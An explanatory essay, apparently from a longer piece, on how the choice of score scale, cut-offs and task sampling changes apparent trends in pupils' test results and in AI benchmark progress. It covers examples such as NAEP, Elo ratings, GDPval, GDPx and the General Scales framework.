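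Suppose pupils' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every pupil improves by 0.5 each year, so the average rises from 0 to 2 over four years. If pupils count as proficient when they score above 1, the proficient share rises from 16% to 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%. Progress appears to speed up and then slow down, although every pupil's pace was steady.

Gaps between groups are even less stable. Suppose one group's average rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and another's from −1 to 0, so the gap between the averages stays at 0.5. An official who set the cut-off at 1 could report that the gap in proficiency had more than tripled, from 4 percentage points to 15. With a cut-off of −1, the official could report that it had halved, from 19 points to 9.

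Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, shows with real data that the size and even the direction of a trend can depend on the cut-off score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government uses to compare states, has three cut-offs, called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Ho calculated how the share of fourth-graders above each cut-off in reading changed from 2003 to 2005. In Arizona, the share rose by 1 percentage point or fell by 2, depending on the cut-off. In Connecticut, it fell by between 1 and 5 points.

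If the share of Arizona's pupils above one level rose while the share above another fell, neither year's pupils did better at every rank. The average score could then rise or fall depending on how the scale is spaced, so whether Arizona's pupils improved overall depends on the scale too. Reporting percentages is therefore not the only reason the results are ambiguous.

Ho therefore used a statistic that depends only on order. It is the probability P that a randomly chosen pupil from the later year outscores a randomly chosen one from the earlier year. A value of 50% means no overall trend. For readers who prefer something like a distance, he converts it to

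V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. V is the distance between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that would give the same P. For example, a P of 60% gives a V of 0.36. No monotone transformation of the test scores changes either number.

Ho used this approach to check whether states' own tests showed more improvement than NAEP. NAEP had 200 trends, covering 50 states, two subjects and two grades. Many states had changed their tests or cut-offs or had not tested the same grades, which left 82 usable state trends. Ho then left out states that reported fewer than three cut-offs, because he needed several points to estimate P. The state tests showed significantly more positive trends than NAEP. Since the comparison didn't rely on either test's units, uneven spacing can't explain the difference. The tests may have covered different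 material, and Ho warns against assuming that only one of the two trends is true.

Calculating P for AI models released in successive years would not reveal an acceleration in capability, because P compares the improvement with the spread among models in each year. If models became more alike, P could rise from 70% to 90% even though the typical model was improving at the same pace. P would also depend on which models the analyst counted, since adding many small, cheap models to one year would change the result.

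### A test-score gap that grows on one scale but not another

Economists have studied when the test-score gap between Black and white American children opens up. Schools seem a more likely cause if the gap grows quickly after children start school than if most of it is already there when they start. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) tested whether the apparent growth depends on the scale used for the scores.

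Bond and Lang examined the gap between Black and white children's reading scores from the start of kindergarten to the end of third grade. They used data from two large studies, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study and a study of the children of people in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. They applied transformations that kept every child in the same order and looked at how the gap changed over time. Plausible transformations greatly reduced the gap's growth in the early school years in the first study and turned its growth into a decline in the second.

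The result shows that we can't tell from the scores how the gap changed without a reason to prefer one scale, not that the gap stayed the same. A follow-up paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2013), offers such a reason. It replaces each score with the average amount of schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed, so the unit is a year of education, which has a meaning outside the test.

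Before correction for random error in the test scores, the gap on this new scale also grew rapidly in the early years, especially in reading. Such error weakens the scores' link with later schooling and squeezes the rescaled scores together. When Bond and Lang corrected for this, the gap was large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, so the apparent growth had come largely from errors in the scores. This result is for a scale based on later schooling, and a scale based on later earnings might give a different one.

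### How much the scale matters in practice

Many researchers reply that these reversals are possible but uncommon, because ordinary scales are not wildly uneven and most rankings and regression results change little after any reasonable transformation. Stevens similarly conceded that averages of ordinal data are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Ho also accepts that averages work well within a single testing programme, and warns mainly about comparing tests with different scales.

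The Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps* gives some support to this reply. It compared changes in average NAEP scores with changes in proficiency rates between 2009 and 2011 for pupils from low-income families. The two measures moved in the same direction in 43 states, neither changed in one, and they disagreed in seven. In six of those seven, one measure changed slightly while the other stayed flat.

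This is good evidence that the two measures usually agree about whether scores went up or down, but much weaker evidence about pace. Every scale preserves the order of scores, which is enough to tell whether a group improved, except in cases like Arizona where the results are mixed. Telling whether it improved faster than before requires comparing the sizes of two gains at different levels. Value-added ratings of teachers also compare gains at different levels, and Ballou found that replacing conventional methods with ones that use only the order of scores changed the ratings.

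A partial answer is to work out how uneven the axis would have to be to reverse a finding. In the example with scores of 60%, 80% and 92%, the second gain was 0.6 times the first, so the slowdown disappears if a point above 80% is worth at least 1.67 times as much as a point below it. On the log-odds scale it is worth 1.79 times as much, so switching between two common scales is enough to reverse the result.

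Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 speed-up is somewhat harder to reverse. The estimate is 1.85-fold, and a speed-up of that size would disappear only if an ECI point gained after April 2024 represented less than 54% as much progress as one gained before. But the 90% interval goes down to 1.3-fold, and a speed-up of that size would disappear if the later points represented less than 77% as much.

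## Alternative measures and benchmark designs

To get a scale with equal units, some researchers start from a unit that already has meaning, such as a win against a rival or a task from someone's job. Others try to measure how demanding each problem is, or choose not to reduce results to a single number.

### Head-to-head ratings

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

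P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives A odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same relationship with strengths instead of ratings:

P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B), where s = 10^(R/400).

To rate AI models this way, a website shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and records which answer they prefer. An analyst then finds the ratings that make the recorded choices most likely. The probability that a model wins is given by the Rasch model's formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the problem's difficulty.

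More games can test whether rating intervals have a consistent meaning. Suppose A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1. The three strengths are then in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, so A should beat C at 6 to 1. If such predictions hold, a 100-point gain improves a player's odds by the same factor against any opponent. Zero strength is also meaningful, because a player with none always loses. Lewis accepts that strength can be a true ratio scale of winning odds.

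As with the two ways of plotting ECI, a steady rise in the rating R is the same progress as exponential growth in the strength s. But if each year's best model beats the previous year's best 64% of the time, that win rate is the same whether we plot R or s.

On 7 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text, code and agent rankings on Arena, a site where millions of users compare models blind, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists two sets of ratings from September. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 1,797 to 1,762 on Arena's web-development ranking, which gives it a 55% chance of winning a comparison. Fable 5.1 led by 1,662 to 1,562 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. If those ratings follow the same formula, Fable 5.1 would win 64% of comparisons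 there. A rating therefore applies only to the kind of work the models were compared on.

Lewis objects that ratings measure how often a model beats others, which is not the same as how good it is at the task. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but this does not show that it is 1,000 times better at programming. Ratings suit chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. Even in chess, the best engines would never lose to a human, partly because they never make an obvious mistake, and Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better than humans.

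A model can rank first by the share of grading criteria it meets while fully meeting them on very few tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria on AA-Briefcase than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

The difficulty of the prompts also affects the gap between models. Suppose the better of two models wins 90% of comparisons on hard prompts, while on easy prompts both answer well and users choose at random. If a fifth of the prompts are hard, the better model wins 58% of the time and leads by 56 points. If half are hard, it wins 70% and leads by 147 points. Users who send harder prompts as models improve would therefore widen the gaps between models.

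### Sampling real work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how much of a defined body of work AI models can do. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task takes a professional an average of seven hours.

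For a subset of 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which, though the writing style sometimes revealed this. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025 with 47.6%, and the top model scored roughly 74% in OpenAI's updated results.

A point on this scale is easier to interpret than a point on a benchmark of assorted problems, but disagreement between graders compresses the scale. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader picks the better piece of work with probability q, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.71 when q is about 0.82. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only 82% of the comparisons. On these assumptions, the rise from 47.6% to 74% means that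 the share of tasks on which the model's work was better rose from 46% to 87%. The real maximum is probably higher than 82%, because graders should agree more often when one piece of work is clearly better.

Counting ties as wins also raises the score at which models match professionals. OpenAI treats 50% as parity, but if a fifth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%.

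Patwardhan and colleagues say the measure has no upper limit, because once models beat the professionals, they can replace the human work with a stronger model's work. This would keep the test useful for ranking new models, but scores from before and after the change would no longer be comparable on one curve, since a 60% win rate against a model doesn't mean the same as a 60% win rate against a person.

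The choice of tasks affects the score even more. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain text and 45% to 48% of the time on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. Assuming a 46% win rate on the other formats, it would score about 30% if half the tasks were plain text and about 43% if a tenth were.

GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis weights the tests in its six industry indices by how often each skill comes up in that industry. Both methods are defensible, but their scores measure different things.

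GDPx, which the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, samples a very different population. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but leaves out government and real estate, which GDPval includes. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* says that GDPx weights every field equally and that models must find the relevant facts themselves, in one case among about 2,000 files. GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs, which Patwardhan and colleagues list as a limitation. They found that models did worse when they got less context.

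Claude Opus 5.5 did best on GDPx, completing 12% of the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%, but it comes first without the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, where safety filters blocked some of the models' work. A reader who wants to know how much professional work AI can do could quote 74% or 12%, depending on the benchmark. These results don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks differ in their fields, instructions and scoring rules.

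OpenAI has also changed the population of tasks it tests. GDPval v2, an internal follow-up to GDPval, uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra did. That gain can't extend the original GDPval curve unless OpenAI runs some of the same models on both versions.

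### Rating what each problem demands

The General Scales framework rates how demanding problems are without using models' results or timing people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and published a later version in *Nature* under the same title (2026). The framework has 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual a problem is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above, and a written guide with examples describes every level.

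GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five of the paper's authors. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the problems and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. At each level, they used only problems rated no higher on any other scale, so that problems that were hard for other reasons wouldn't distort the curve. They fitted a logistic curve to the points and defined the model's ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

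Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and solved 62% of the problems used for that curve. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest problems would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The fit gives most difficulty levels equal weight regardless of how many problems they contain, so adding many problems of one difficulty doesn't change the result. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model's ability also stays the same when researchers add other models.

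The ratings predict results on individual problems fairly well. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would solve a problem. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen problem the model solves than to a randomly chosen problem it fails. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Problems being predicted | From demand ratings | From a language model trained on the questions' text |
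|---|---|---|
| New problems of familiar types | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Problems from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Problems from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The advantage appears only on unfamiliar material, where prediction is most useful. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predictions for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to be the predictions' AUROC (0.88 and 0.87), which is not the share of predictions that were correct.

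The ratings also show that most demands in the collection cluster in the middle of the scales, with very few good problems at level 5 or above. The clustering arose partly because Zhou and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%. Some benchmarks, such as one on date arithmetic, have low demands throughout. Zhou and colleagues called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its problems had an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. The benchmarks met this standard for fewer than half of the abilities their makers claimed to measure.

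One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard version. All three are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The two OlymMATH versions make similar demands except that the hard one requires moderately more reasoning, so that increase was enough to remove most of the model's score.

Zhou and colleagues claim that their scales are ratio scales, on which a problem at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. This is hard to accept because the ratios depend on where the numbering starts. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a problem at level l, so about one in 10 can solve a problem at level 2 and one in 1,000 can solve one at level 4. If the levels had been numbered by the exponent, these would be levels 1 and 3, and the harder problem would seem three times as demanding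 instead of twice. Treating each tenfold drop in the number of solvers as an equal step is also a choice. In addition, the raters judged the levels without checking them against large samples of people.

The estimated abilities of the strongest models also depend on an invented result of zero success at level 20, which gets half of the total weight in the curve fit. If a model still solves many problems at level 5, this invented point and the logistic shape largely determine its estimated ability. Adding harder problems would reduce that dependence.

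### Designing for an even spread

Once a benchmark's makers have estimated the difficulty of each problem, they can correct an uneven spread by changing the problems' weights. In the earlier example, 60 all-or-nothing problems lie between difficulties 5 and 6, and 40 are spread over the other nine units. If each of the 60 is worth one-sixth of a point and each of the 40 is worth 2.25 points, every unit of difficulty contributes 10 points, so steady progress gives a straight line.

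The correction makes the score less precise, because 40 problems now determine 90% of it. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted benchmark is about as precise as one with 49 equally weighted problems. Weighting also can't help where the benchmark has no problems, as in the example with a gap from 2 to 8.

Adaptive testing chooses problems separately for each model. The program starts with a problem of medium difficulty, then gives a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure, and keeps updating its estimate of the model's capability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies this method to language models. The result is an estimated capability rather than a percentage of problems solved, so an uneven supply of problems across difficulty levels affects its precision but shouldn't bias it.

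The saving comes from skipping problems that are far too easy or too hard for the model. Suppose a collection has 1,000 problems with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10, each with a discrimination of 1. For a model with a capability of 5, the 400 problems within two units of that level provide 77% of the information of all 1,000. *Scales++* (2025) also aims to reduce the cost of testing, but it uses GPT-4o's ratings of a benchmark's problems on 16 of the General Scales to select a subset.

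Both methods need a scale for judging difficulty. Suppose models can do tasks of up to one hour in the first year, and the limit doubles every year. One benchmark has 32 tasks, with lengths spaced one hour apart from 1 to 32 hours. Another has six tasks, each twice as long as the one before, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours.

| Year | Longest task solved | Score, tasks even in hours | Score, tasks even in doublings |
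|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 3% | 17% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 6% | 33% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 13% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 16 hours | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 32 hours | 100% | 100% |

Both benchmarks space their problems evenly, but one uses equal steps in hours and the other uses doublings, so progress looks explosive on the first and steady on the second. Choosing between them means deciding whether an hour or a doubling counts as an equal step in difficulty. Estimating difficulty from models' results, as adaptive tests do, still requires this decision, because the choice of link function determines which steps count as equal. An even spread is still useful because it makes this assumption explicit and prevents an accidental cluster of problems from creating a jump in the curve.

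### Milestones and side-by-side judgements

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4. OpenAI also reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, and 100% on ExploitBench. The curves for all three benchmarks have little or no room to show further progress. In the same announcement, OpenAI said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, a kind of achievement that has no maximum score.

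A milestone is a specific achievement with a date, so it doesn't depend on the choice of score scale. FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer, but whose proposed solutions a program can check. Epoch AI says such tasks may not suit a simple accuracy score, but each one is a valuable case study. A reader can ask what the problem required, how much help the model had and why mathematicians had not solved it.

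Counting the solved problems would turn the collection back into a benchmark, with jumps wherever several problems need the same technique. The date of a solution also depends on when somebody first gives the problem to a capable model. Commentators can make almost any period look remarkable if they choose milestones after models have reached them. Publishing the list in advance avoids this. Vaintrob suggests testing how well people can predict the order in which models will complete tasks, which would show whether a list reflects a real order of difficulty.

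Optimisation problems fall between milestones and scores. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much faster AI systems can make numerical programs run. Epoch AI points out that such measures can continue past the human record, and running time is a ratio scale. But a program that runs four times as fast may be far harder to find than one that runs twice as fast, so the speedup measures the value of the result better than the ability needed to achieve it.

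For work that a program can't grade, Epoch AI suggests using contests and reviews in which people already judge each other's work. The official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Models could similarly submit articles to law reviews or enter short-story competitions. These results are easier to understand than a percentage score, but they come slowly and in small numbers. Comparing an old and a new model's outputs is quicker, though whoever picks the examples can make the difference look large or small.

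### Speed-ups, revenue and spending

The speed-up of human work has a clear unit, the ratio of the time a task takes without AI to the time it takes with AI. Suppose a professional needs T hours to do a task and r hours to check a model's attempt. If the attempt is good enough with probability p, and the professional otherwise does the whole task, the expected time is r + (1 − p)T, ignoring the model's running time.

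GDPval's tasks take seven hours on average, and graders needed a little over an hour for each comparison. If checking takes one hour and the GDPval score is treated as p, the probability that the model's work is acceptable, a score of 47.6% gives a speed-up of 1.5, a score of 74% gives 2.5, and a perfect score would give 7. The last 26 points would therefore raise the speed-up far more than the 26 before them, so the score itself should not be treated as a measure of usefulness. These speed-ups are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that the professional always recognises bad work.

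Measured speed-ups have been less impressive. Lewis notes that METR's studies of software engineers in 2025 and 2026 found effects on productivity from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats, while time horizons grew from about one hour to about five. People may also use AI to make their work more pleasant instead of faster, which a timing study would not measure.

Lewis thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. Everyone knows why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but it is unclear whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300. Most accounts of AI transforming the world also involve drastic economic changes, so if those changes never appear in the economic data, the transformation may not have happened.

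Economic indicators give different pictures of AI progress. Company revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, but effects on employment are hard to detect. Revenue can come from subsidised prices or from AI companies buying from each other. A small advantage can also earn a large reward when customers all want the best product, so what they pay isn't proportional to benchmark points. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on Artificial Analysis' strategy and operations index, over 100 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scored 12 points higher.

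Economic effects also lag behind capabilities. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies and regulators had to adapt. They built GDPval partly to measure what models can do before firms adopt them. A burst of revenue in 2026 might come from a capability that models gained in 2025, so a revenue curve is a poor guide to when AI progress sped up.

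Figures for spending on research and computing are available sooner. They measure AI's inputs, not its outputs, but they can still help explain a trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR instead attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Both explanations depend on the acceleration in the capability index being real, which spending figures can't establish.
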